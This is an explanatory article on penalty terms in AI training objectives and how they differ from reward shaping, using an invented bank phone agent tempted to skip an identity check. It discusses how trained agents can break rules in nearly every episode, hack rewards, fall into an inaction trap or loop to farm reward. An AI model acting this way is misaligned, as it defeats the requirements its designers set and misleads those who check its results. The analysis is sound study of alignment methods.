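# Enforcing AI Alignment with Penalty Terms, and How This Differs from Reward Shaping

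## What a penalty-based scheme consists of

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their designers and users intend. Designers build most modern AI systems by optimisation, in which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system to raise a numerical score of its behaviour. In a penalty-based scheme, the designers also specify a requirement, measure how badly the behaviour violates it, and subtract a corresponding penalty from the score. The training that encourages success then also discourages violations.

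The idea has no single author. It appears in engineering papers on phone agents and chatbots, in a theoretical proposal modelled on economic institutions, and in informal essays on how to keep a very capable AI safe. All of these use mathematics from constrained optimisation.

### A phone agent and an identity check

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) starts with the example of an AI agent that phones a bank to settle a customer's billing dispute. The bank requires an identity check before anyone accesses the account. An agent that bypasses the check may settle disputes faster, and a customer who looks only at the result will see nothing wrong. Li and Shi consider such an agent unfit for use, however good its results.

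The agent's policy gives the probability of each thing it might say or do at each point in a call. In a language model, the weights determine the policy. The reward scores what the designers want, say 1 for a settled dispute and 0 for any other ending. The cost separately scores how badly the agent violates a requirement, say 1 for a call in which it skips the check and 0 otherwise. Both vary from call to call, so the theory uses their averages. J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected cost. The budget, d, is the largest expected cost allowed. Setting d = 0 means that the agent must never skip the check, while d = 0.05 allows it to skip the check in an average of one call in twenty.

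The objective is the quantity that training tries to maximize. If that quantity is J_R(π) alone, it doesn't include the identity check.

### The general form

A penalty-based scheme puts the check into the objective by maximising, over policies π,

J_R(π) − penalty(J_C(π), d)

Anyone who wants to build such a scheme has to supply four parts:

- a signal that scores violations, without which J_C has no value;
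- a budget d;
- a penalty function, which turns the cost and the budget into an amount to subtract;
- a penalty coefficient, the number that multiplies this function and so sets its weight against reward.

The signal for the identity check can be quite mechanical. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, simulated callers ring a fictional bank's card desk. The caller must give a card's last four digits, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Automatic checks afterwards score whether the agent verified the caller before acting and kept account details private until it had done so. Li and Shi use a similar method during training, where a fixed set of rules immediately flags violations based on the situation and the action just taken. Whether an answer is harmful is harder to reduce to rules, so Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe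 RLHF*, train a cost model, a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a harm score between 0 and 1.

The two groups also use different penalty functions, and others are possible. Li and Shi subtract a fixed λ for every violation, with no allowance, which on average comes to λ·J_C(π). This formula fits their scheme only roughly, because they rescale the reward and the penalty separately before combining them. Pandit and colleagues use a rectified penalty, ρ·max(0, J_C(π) − d), which is zero as long as the policy stays within its budget d.

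Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent settles 60% of disputes when it goes through the check and 80% when it skips it. A policy that skips the check on a share q of its calls then has J_R = 0.6 + 0.2q and J_C = q. Suppose also that the penalty is rectified, with a budget of d = 0.05. If ρ is 0.1, always skipping scores 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.705, while staying at the budget scores 0.61, so the best policy under this objective breaks the rule on every call. If ρ is 0.5, always skipping scores 0.325, so staying at the budget is better. The best policy changes at ρ = 0.2, which equals the expected reward gained by skipping a check. Even with the larger coefficient, the best policy still skips the check on 5% of calls, because the penalty is zero up to the budget.

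### How training raises an objective

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to increase an objective of this kind when a system has to act. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, and without anyone labeling the correct actions, training makes the choices that led to more reward more probable. Eventually the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm.

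A common method for training language-model agents samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Steps from above-average attempts become more likely, and steps from below-average attempts become less likely. Li and Shi point out that when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the differences from the average are zero and the policy does not change. If ten calls all settle the dispute but only five include the identity check, a reward based only on the outcome gives no signal about the check. Subtracting λ from the reward of each call that skipped the check puts the compliant calls λ/2 above the average and the others λ/2 below. Li and Shi apply the penalty to the offending action itself, so the training algorithm does not have to identify which moment of a long call was at fault.

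Much of what people want from a chatbot is too hard to put into a rule, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a response to that. The standard recipe, as Lambert lays it out, first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the last step, called policy optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The objective in this step is

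expected r − β·D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the same model as it was before this step. Designers add this KL penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy that drifts far enough can produce answers that score well but that nobody wants, which is one form of reward hacking.

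The KL penalty fits the general form above, with distance from the reference model as the cost, a budget of zero and β as the coefficient. So penalties were part of ordinary language-model training before anyone proposed them for particular safety rules. Not all training uses them, however. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of a larger process that also trains models on rewards a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. For training on verifiable rewards, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting β to zero.

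### The proposal in its simplest form

Stripped of notation, the proposal is that if a forbidden act costs more than it gains, an optimiser will not choose it.

*Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022) gives a clear statement of the idea, applied to hypothetical AI systems capable of overpowering humanity. It argues that designers only need to make a catastrophic loophole less attractive than the alternatives, not impossible. If the penalty for subjugating humanity exceeds the gain, the system will do something else. The essay responds to a familiar style of argument, in which someone proposes a goal for such a system, a critic finds a catastrophic loophole, the proposer adds a restriction, and the critic finds another loophole. People tend to conclude that restrictions are hopeless, but titotal replies that each one makes the catastrophe harder to bring about. In one of the essay's schemes,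 a machine that makes paperclips gets no credit for any of them once its actions have caused a human death, which amounts to a penalty as large as the whole remaining reward.

Readers of the essay raised two objections that seem strong. Restrictions devised by the same people share the same blind spots, so a second one may reduce the risk much less than the first did. And a system restricted to small, short tasks may be of little use for the long-range planning that people want from it. titotal also sets aside the question of how to get the written goal into the machine. That question matters a lot for trained systems, because nobody installs an objective in a language model directly, and training instead produces a policy that scored well on the objective.

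Li and Shi's small-scale experiments give the simple version some support. They trained open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as "verify a precondition before acting". Models trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, violations fell close to zero and task success stayed high. On TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer, a penalty on destructive actions cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, although the model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without it. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents make live phone calls, but none of the experiments involved such calls.

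The penalty did not achieve this by itself, either. The full method also gave credit for compliant actions, seeded training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliance, and phased out the extra signals once the model complied. Without the credit and the demonstrations, results varied too much between runs to be reliable.

Two of the failures bear on the simple statement. When Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for faulty steps and no reward for finished proofs, its success rate fell to zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. They call this the inaction trap. In another experiment, built to resemble the bank's identity check, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected document. The agent never tried this, so every method that relied on rewards alone failed. A single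 demonstration fixed the problem. An optimiser will replace a penalised act with a better one only if the objective still favours acting over doing nothing and the optimiser has encountered the better act during training.

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building the penalties into the AI itself. The AI would consist of modules that compete for computing resources under rules set by a designer. If one module helps to make up an answer that contradicts facts held by another, the conflict uses up resources, and the modules responsible get a smaller share in later rounds. This is meant to make honesty the strategy that uses the fewest resources, without an outside supervisor judging each answer. The paper contains no experiments, and Chai acknowledges that some problems remain unsolved. Someone still has to decide which values the penalties should enforce, and the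 modules might settle on noncommittal answers that incur hardly any penalty, which is the same inaction trap that Li and Shi describe, though Chai reaches it through economics.

### Penalties, constraints, shaping terms and filters

The terms "penalty", "constraint" and "shaping" have different meanings, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. A constraint is a requirement that every valid solution must meet, whatever its reward. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety methods for AI agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the constrained problem as maximising expected reward subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. Sequential problems of this kind are called constrained Markov decision processes. Reward shaping adds terms to a reward to speed up learning, and its strict, potential-based form provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A filter blocks certain outputs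 or actions of a finished system before they reach the world.

| | Does it change which behaviour is best? | Can the system trade it against reward? | Does it act after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty term | Yes, if the coefficient is large enough | Yes, at a rate that the coefficient sets | Only if the system also uses the penalised objective at run time |
| Constraint | Yes, if the best behaviour would otherwise break it | No | Only if something also checks it at run time |
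| Shaping term (potential-based) | No | There is nothing to trade | No |
| Filter on outputs | No, it blocks behaviour without re-ranking it | No | Yes |

The entries describe each device on its own, but in practice people combine them. For example, many methods for solving a constrained problem use a penalty and adjust its weight during training.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a follow-up to the bank test, illustrates the last row. Its agent answers a utility company's billing line, and every tool that opens an account is blocked until the caller has passed verification. Three failed attempts lock further verification. A large enough reward would outweigh a penalty, but no reward would get the agent past the block on these tools. However, such a block covers only what a tool can check. The agent must also not record a caller's promise to pay later as a payment, and for that the designers rely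 on written instructions and checks of the result. Qi and colleagues see training and run-time safeguards as complementary, since training makes violations rarer and the safeguards catch some of the rest.

Advocates of penalties often claim more for them than the first row of the table supports. Pandit and colleagues write that their rectified penalty "enforces" the safety constraint and guarantees that the trained model meets it, though they specify that it does so on average over answers, not for each one. Li and Shi present their penalty as something an outcome reward could never supply, yet they call the extra signals "path shaping" and remove them once the model complies.

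That leaves three claims to test: that penalties enforce a requirement rather than merely discourage violations, that they differ in kind from reward shaping, and that they come with guarantees. The claim about guarantees may matter most to the bank's customers, because an agent with a budget of 0.05 can meet its requirement on average and still skip the identity check on one call in twenty.

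## Penalty functions and how large the penalty must be

A penalty's shape and size determine whether it enforces a requirement or only discourages violations. Most methods use one of four shapes. We can compare them using a policy's excess cost, x = J_C(π) − d, which is positive when the policy exceeds its budget and negative when it is under budget.

| Penalty | Amount subtracted | Inside the budget (x < 0) | Outside the budget (x > 0) | Slope at the boundary |
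|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | λ·x | Negative, so it works as a bonus for unused budget | Grows in proportion to the excess | λ on both sides |
| Quadratic | κ·max(0, x)² | Zero | Grows with the square of the excess | Zero on both sides |
| Rectified | ρ·max(0, x) | Zero | Grows in proportion to the excess | Jumps from zero to ρ |
| Logarithmic barrier | −μ·log(−x) | Rises without limit as x approaches zero | Infinite | Infinite just inside |

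The designers choose the coefficients λ, κ, ρ and μ. The linear penalty differs from the phone-agent scheme's λ·J_C(π) only by the constant λd, which doesn't change which policy is best.

The slopes matter because each training step moves the policy towards more cost if the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty, and towards less cost if it does not. The invented phone agent settles 0.2 more disputes on average for each identity check it skips, and its budget allows it to skip 5% of checks. The best policy skips exactly 5% if the penalty's slope is below 0.2 just inside the budget and above 0.2 just outside it.

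### What each shape does at the boundary

A linear penalty has the same slope on both sides, so it cannot pass this test. The best policy skips every check when λ is below 0.2 and none when λ is above 0.2, even though the budget would allow some skips. All policies tie at λ = 0.2, and none of these results depend on the budget.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) explains why a constant slope inside the budget makes policies over-cautious. In its example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond without falling in. If the objective keeps rewarding the robot for lowering a risk that is already acceptable, that reward can outweigh the reward for reaching the rock. The robot then stays so far from the water that it never gets there.

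A quadratic penalty has a slope of 2κx at an excess of x over the budget, which is close to zero when x is small. The reward's slope is 0.2, so the best policy exceeds the budget until the two slopes are equal, at x = 0.1/κ. The phone agent skips 15% of checks with κ = 1, 6% with κ = 10, and 5.1% with κ = 100. No finite κ brings this down to 5%. The same thing happens whenever going slightly over the budget would increase the reward, which is normally the case if the constraint matters at all.

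The usual remedy is to raise the coefficient in stages. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) uses a quadratic penalty to limit the variance of a policy's total reward, with an investment portfolio as its example. The paper describes solving the penalised problem for one coefficient, then increasing the coefficient and solving again from the previous solution. The solutions approach that of the constrained problem as the coefficient grows.

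In the phone example, κ must be at least 0.1/ε to keep the excess below some small ε. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) derive the same 1/ε growth in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* for a much broader class of problems, in which a policy should explore its surroundings as evenly as possible within a safety limit.

A rectified penalty passes the test for every ρ above 0.2, the threshold found earlier for the phone agent, because its slope jumps from zero to ρ at the boundary. A penalty is called exact if, at some finite coefficient, the penalised objective has the same best policies as the constrained problem. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced a rectified penalty to constrained policy optimisation because it is exact, and they believe they were the first to approach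 the problem through exact penalties.

A logarithmic barrier affects policies that are still within the budget. Its slope at a distance −x from the boundary is μ/(−x), so the best policy stops short of the budget. The phone agent stops 5μ short, skipping 4.5% of checks with μ = 0.001 and 4.95% with μ = 0.0001. To bring the policy closer to the budget, the coefficient μ has to shrink towards zero rather than grow.

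A barrier has the advantage of erring on the compliant side, but it works only for a policy that already meets the constraint. Zhang and colleagues point out that an initial policy often doesn't, and then needs a separate recovery procedure before training can begin. A barrier would therefore not work as the first step for models like those that Li and Shi trained on outcomes alone.

Hazra and colleagues propose a compromise penalty that grows linearly once the policy is over budget. When the policy is under budget, it earns a bonus for the unused budget, but the slope of that bonus fades exponentially as the unused amount grows. The policy therefore has a reason to slow down before it reaches the limit but little reason to stay far below it. They state a theorem that the penalized problem also has the same solution as the constrained problem when the penalty coefficient is large enough.

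The phone example suggests that the method isn't quite exact. Just inside the boundary, the slope of the penalty equals its coefficient, and if the coefficient is above 0.2, the best policy stops short of the boundary. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a bonus that fades over a scale of 0.02, it skips 3.2% of checks instead of 5%. The method gives up a little reward for a safety margin, which could well be worthwhile when the estimates of cost are noisy.

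### When a finite coefficient is enough

Call the expected reward of the best compliant policy J*. Under a rectified penalty, a policy with excess cost x > 0 scores J_R(π) − ρx. It loses to the best compliant policy if

ρ > (J_R(π) − J*) / x

The right-hand side is the extra reward the policy earns per unit of excess cost. If this ratio has a finite maximum over all policies that break the budget, any ρ above that maximum makes the penalty exact.

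The ratio of extra reward to excess cost may have no maximum. Suppose the extra reward equals the square root of the excess cost, so the ratio grows as the excess shrinks. An excess of 0.01 then gives an extra reward of 0.1, a ratio of 10, while an excess of 0.0001 gives 0.01, a ratio of 100. For any penalty coefficient ρ, the best policy exceeds the budget by 1/(4ρ²), which shrinks quickly as ρ grows but never reaches zero.

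Papers on the subject usually state the condition in terms of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint at which extra reward and extra cost balance. Suppose there is a weight λ* such that no policy, compliant or not, scores more than J* on

J_R(π) − λ*·(J_C(π) − d)

This property is called strong duality. Rearranging it shows that the ratio above is never larger than λ*, so a finite coefficient is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a version with several constraints, in which ρ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier, though it actually has to be strictly larger. For example, the phone agent's multiplier is 0.2, and with ρ = 0.2 every policy that skips between 5% and 100% of checks scores 0.61.

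Slater's condition is a standard way to establish strong duality. In problems with a suitable convex structure, strong duality holds if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. This seems to be a problem for a budget of zero, since no policy can have a negative rate of violations.

However, Wolf and colleagues note that Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the constraint is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, as it is for expected violations, the existence of a single compliant policy is enough. So for problems with finitely many situations and actions, a rectified penalty can be exact even for "never skip the check".

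Constraints that apply separately in every situation are harder to handle. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses an exact penalty for such a constraint, with a separate multiplier for each state the system can be in. The penalty coefficient must be at least as large as the largest multiplier, but in some critically dangerous states the multiplier may tend to infinity, for example when no available action keeps the future cost within its limit. The penalty then gives only a sub-optimal solution, which the method uses as the starting point for a second stage.

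### Three policies and one budget

The differences are easiest to see with only a few options, so suppose training can produce just three policies and the budget is a violation rate of 0.05. The table lists each policy's score under a linear penalty, λ·J_C(π), and under a rectified penalty, with two coefficients for each.

| Policy | Reward | Violation rate | Linear, λ = 50 | Linear, λ = 70 | Rectified, ρ = 60 | Rectified, ρ = 100 |
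|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | **6** |
| Reckless | 10 | 0.10 | **5** | 3 | **7** | 5 |

The designers want the moderate policy because it earns the most reward within the budget, but no linear penalty makes it the highest-scoring policy. It beats the cautious policy only if 6 − 0.05λ > 4, or λ < 40, and it beats the reckless policy only if 6 − 0.05λ > 10 − 0.10λ, or λ > 80. No value of λ meets both conditions. The reckless policy scores highest when λ is below 60, and the cautious policy does when λ is above 60.

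As a designer raises λ, the violation rate therefore drops from twice the budget straight to zero, and reward falls from 10 to 4. No value of λ selects the moderate policy. On a graph of reward against violation rate, the straight line between the cautious and reckless policies passes through a reward of 7 at the budget. The moderate policy earns only 6 there, and a linear penalty never selects a point below such a line.

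With a rectified penalty, the cautious and moderate policies keep their full rewards, and the reckless policy scores 10 − 0.05ρ. That is less than the moderate policy's 6 once ρ exceeds 80. The ratio from the previous section is also 4/0.05 = 80, since the reckless policy's reward is 4 higher than the moderate policy's and its excess cost is 0.05.

The linear penalty switches policies at a weight of 60, but setting ρ = 60 is not enough, because the reckless policy still scores higher, by 7 to 6. The rule about Lagrange multipliers doesn't apply here because these three policies do not satisfy strong duality. At a weight of 60, the cautious and reckless policies both score 7 on the expression that should never exceed J* = 6, and at any other weight at least one policy scores 7 or more. If the system could also choose at random between the cautious and reckless policies, strong duality would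 hold and the threshold for ρ would drop to 60.

The quadratic penalty and the logarithmic barrier behave differently here than they did for the phone agent. The quadratic penalty selects the moderate policy when κ·0.05² > 4, or κ > 1,600. It is exact at a finite coefficient because no policy lies just beyond the budget. A model with billions of adjustable weights will normally have many policies that exceed the budget very slightly, so the quadratic penalty is unlikely to be exact in practice. The logarithmic barrier always selects the cautious policy because the moderate one is on the boundary, where the barrier is infinite.

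### The bound in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*

For a language model, nobody can list all the policies that break the budget and work out how much reward each one gains. Pandit and colleagues avoid this with a bound that needs only the range of possible rewards. They prove that if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, and the coefficient ρ is at least R_max/ε, then the policy π̂ that maximises the objective with a rectified penalty has an expected cost of at most d + ε.

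The argument takes a few lines. Let π* be the best policy within the budget. Its penalty is zero, so its penalised score is just J_R(π*). Since π̂ has the highest penalised score of all,

J_R(π̂) − ρ·max(0, J_C(π̂) − d) ≥ J_R(π*)

Moving the terms around gives

max(0, J_C(π̂) − d) ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*)) / ρ

The excess cost is therefore no larger than the gap in reward divided by the coefficient ρ. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the gap is at most R_max, so ρ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the excess within ε.

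But the theorem only assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so the gap can be as large as 2R_max, and the coefficient has to be at least 2R_max/ε. The published proof omits the factor of two because it assumes that the score of π* is at least zero.

A small example shows that the factor matters. Let R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem's coefficient is 100. Suppose the only compliant policy has an expected reward of −10, while another policy has an expected reward of 10 and an excess cost of 0.15, which is above ε. The second policy scores 10 − 15 = −5 and beats the compliant one. Doubling the coefficient to ρ = 200 lowers its score to 10 − 30 = −20, so the compliant policy wins.

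Negative rewards are quite possible in RLHF, because the comparisons used to train a reward model determine only the differences between scores and leave the zero point largely arbitrary. The mistake is easy to correct, though, and the corrected bound is a useful general statement about rectified penalties.

The theorem also states that π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, which follows from the same inequality. This is a limited advantage, because the two rewards are equal if π̂ stays within the budget, and π̂ can earn more only by exceeding it.

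The bound doesn't account for how reward and cost are related, so it can be much larger than necessary. In the three-policy example, any ε below 0.05 excludes the reckless policy. With R_max = 10 and ε just below 0.05, the original formula gives a coefficient of just over 200 and the corrected one gives just over 400, although anything above 80 is enough. The bound also goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, even where an exact penalty exists.

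The larger problem is that the bound gives no useful guarantee for the model that Pandit and colleagues trained. They write that in practice they use a fixed, moderate coefficient and that their algorithm uses no information about R_max. They list a coefficient of 20 and a limit of 50 on the size of scores. If that limit serves as R_max, the original formula guarantees an excess of at most 2.5, and the corrected one an excess of at most 5. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so with a budget in that range the excess can never be more than 1, and neither guarantee rules anything out.

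Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a coefficient of 10,000, but in tests a coefficient of 30 already made answers much less helpful. The actual scores may have covered a much narrower range than the limit allows, which would tighten the bound, but the coefficient was not chosen on that basis. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy, which training only approximates.

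The listed budgets of −0.4 and −0.5 are also impossible to meet, because the paper defines cost as a number between 0 and 1. Every policy therefore exceeds the budget, the penalty never switches off, and the rectified penalty is in effect a linear one with λ = 20. The negative values may be left over from Safe RLHF, an earlier method whose cost scores are negative for safe answers. If the training code used a similar scale, the penalty could have switched off. But on the scale the paper defines, the model was not trained with the kind of penalty the theorem covers.

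### The trouble with a very large coefficient

In theory, raising ρ beyond the threshold leaves the best policy unchanged, so designers who don't know the threshold might choose a very large coefficient. However, training relies on estimates of reward and cost from a limited number of attempts, and a large coefficient magnifies the estimation errors.

Zhang and colleagues quantify part of this problem for their method, which estimates how a new policy will behave from data produced by the previous policy. The worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to the penalty coefficient ρ, the number of constraints, and the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Making ρ ten times as large therefore allows ten times the error, unless the policy changes much less at each step.

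The designers therefore want the penalty coefficient ρ to be a little above the largest Lagrange multiplier, whose value they don't know. One version of the method raises the coefficient step by step, up to a cap, and stops an update when the new policy has moved too far from the old one. Another rescales the estimates of reward and cost to a common range, so that one fixed coefficient can work for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, such as collecting apples while avoiding bombs, and report stable training over a wide range of coefficients.

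Wolf and colleagues found something similar for a quadratic penalty in a small grid world. Once the coefficient was large enough to keep the policy within its limit, raising it further mostly slowed training and barely changed the result. Training took about 2,200 rounds to settle with a coefficient of 0.005 and about 10,000 with a coefficient of 100.

Guaranteeing precision takes far more computation. In their analysis, the number of simulated runs needed for an excess of at most ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by about 64. They expect that better methods could reduce this number, and their experiments suggest that the estimate is too pessimistic.

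In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large coefficients, and that without them policies are either too conservative or keep breaking the constraint.

Their own method combines a Lagrange multiplier with a squared rectified penalty. The multiplier supplies the slope that a quadratic penalty lacks at the constraint boundary. The method also divides the penalty by the square of the cost's sensitivity to the policy's parameters. This strengthens the correction where the cost barely responds and weakens it where a small change could overshoot.

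Differences in the tasks and the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues apply may explain part of this disagreement. The evidence for language models is thin but favours the less optimistic view. Pandit and colleagues found that coefficients between 3 and 10 left many answers to adversarial prompts unsafe, while a coefficient of 30, three times the top of that range, suppressed useful answers.

### The coefficient as a price

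A penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between reward and violations, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way. For the phone agent, ρ = 0.5 means that each skipped check beyond the allowance subtracts half the reward for settling one dispute.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the trade-offs that penalties imply in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications that train driving policies with reinforcement learning and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten had reward functions that allowed this calculation.

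Their first check compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher.

The reward function for the driving simulator CARLA shows how a penalty can be too small. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car and 2 points for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

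The second check adds a successful trip and asks how reliable a car must be before driving scores as well as staying parked. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the break-even point satisfies

score(parked) = p·score(success) + (1 − p)·score(crash)

One of the two remaining reward functions is for training a car to cross an intersection. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. Trying to cross and waiting therefore have the same expected score when the probability of crossing safely is p = 0.835.

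So driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car completes about five crossings for every crash. With crossings of about 20 metres, that is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Even a penalty ten times as large as the reward for success therefore permits a car that is too dangerous for the road.

The strictest of the nine reward functions is from LeTS-Drive, a system whose collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. Under this function, a car breaks even if it crashes once every 1.02 kilometres. The paper lists a score of −515.71 for the crash, which is inconsistent with that distance, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which does produce 1.02 kilometres.

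For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States from police-reported collisions. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions gives a higher reward for driving than for staying parked when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

These figures are rough. They depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, the estimate for drunk teenagers applies a general risk factor to that age group, and one of the nine systems was built for a racing game. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a lot.

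For the intersection car to break even at one crash every 2,000 kilometres, about the drunk teenager's rate, the collision penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10. With coefficients that large, the estimation errors described above become a serious problem.

Most designers also set the penalty for a crash without first working out how bad a crash is. Researchers from eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

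The paper suggests expressing everything in money as one alternative. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small risks of death against costs. Using money would make the price of a crash visible to people who could object to it, though it would not settle what that price should be.

Knox and colleagues also consider a defence of low penalties. Early in training a car crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is large, the best available policy may be not to move (the inaction trap). They suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. They classify this temporary reduction as reward shaping, because only the final penalty reflects how much risk the designers accept.

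## How a penalty differs from reward shaping

Knox and colleagues use the term "reward shaping" only for temporarily reducing a collision penalty, but many other researchers use it more loosely for any penalty. A penalty itself is reward shaping only in this looser sense.

The strict meaning of reward shaping grew out of a failed experiment. Reinforcement learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent gained points for moving closer to the goal but lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

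Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designers add 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The agent can then gain 1 per round trip by going back and forth, which in the long run gives more reward than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designers added anything.

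### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general theorem in 1999. The designers assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s that the agent can be in. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, they add to its reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full. The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even if the designers choose the potentials badly.

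The proof is easiest to follow for an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃. After discounting, the shaping terms are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) for the first step;
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) for the second step;
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) for the third step.

Each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left, and for an episode of N steps,

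total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) can differ between policies, because different actions can lead to different end states. It goes to zero in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designers have to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can stop. Shaping then subtracts the same constant from J_R for every policy, so it preserves the full ranking of policies, not just which ones are best.

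Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where breaking this condition makes the wrong end state score higher. One end state gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero at the start, the first scores 900 and the second 109. The condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, so the potential of whatever state the agent has reached must then count as zero.

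Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimates of progress as potentials to shape another agent's reward. They conclude that these estimates can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policies. In their test on a three-state task, the best policy stays the same even when the potentials are 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

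However, their figures imply that they did not set the potential to zero at the end. They report that a potential of 1 everywhere lowers the best policy's value from 0.9 to 0.71, but under the theorem it should fall to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the leftover term γ²Φ(s₂) with γ = 0.9. This term did no harm in the cases they tried, but with a potential of −2 on the end state and zero elsewhere, the best policy would be to never finish the task.

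Their full method has a related gap. Its potential depends on the agent's current subgoal, and the shaping term uses the old subgoal to compute the potential both before and after a step. The potentials therefore don't cancel when the subgoal changes, and the proof doesn't cover those steps.

The theorem also has a converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that any added term without the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the best policy for some combination of rewards and environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the best policy, but it adds no guidance. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for γ = 1: the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop, or the agent may gain by going round it.

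Despite the converse, some other terms leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks, so designers who know something about the task can safely use a wider range of terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations of a reward that preserve the best policies.

### The identity check with a potential and with a penalty

A small invented version of the phone agent's task shows the difference. Settling a dispute adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and γ = 1. Verifying the caller before settling takes two steps and gives a total reward of 8. Skipping the check takes one step and gives 9, so skipping is the best policy.

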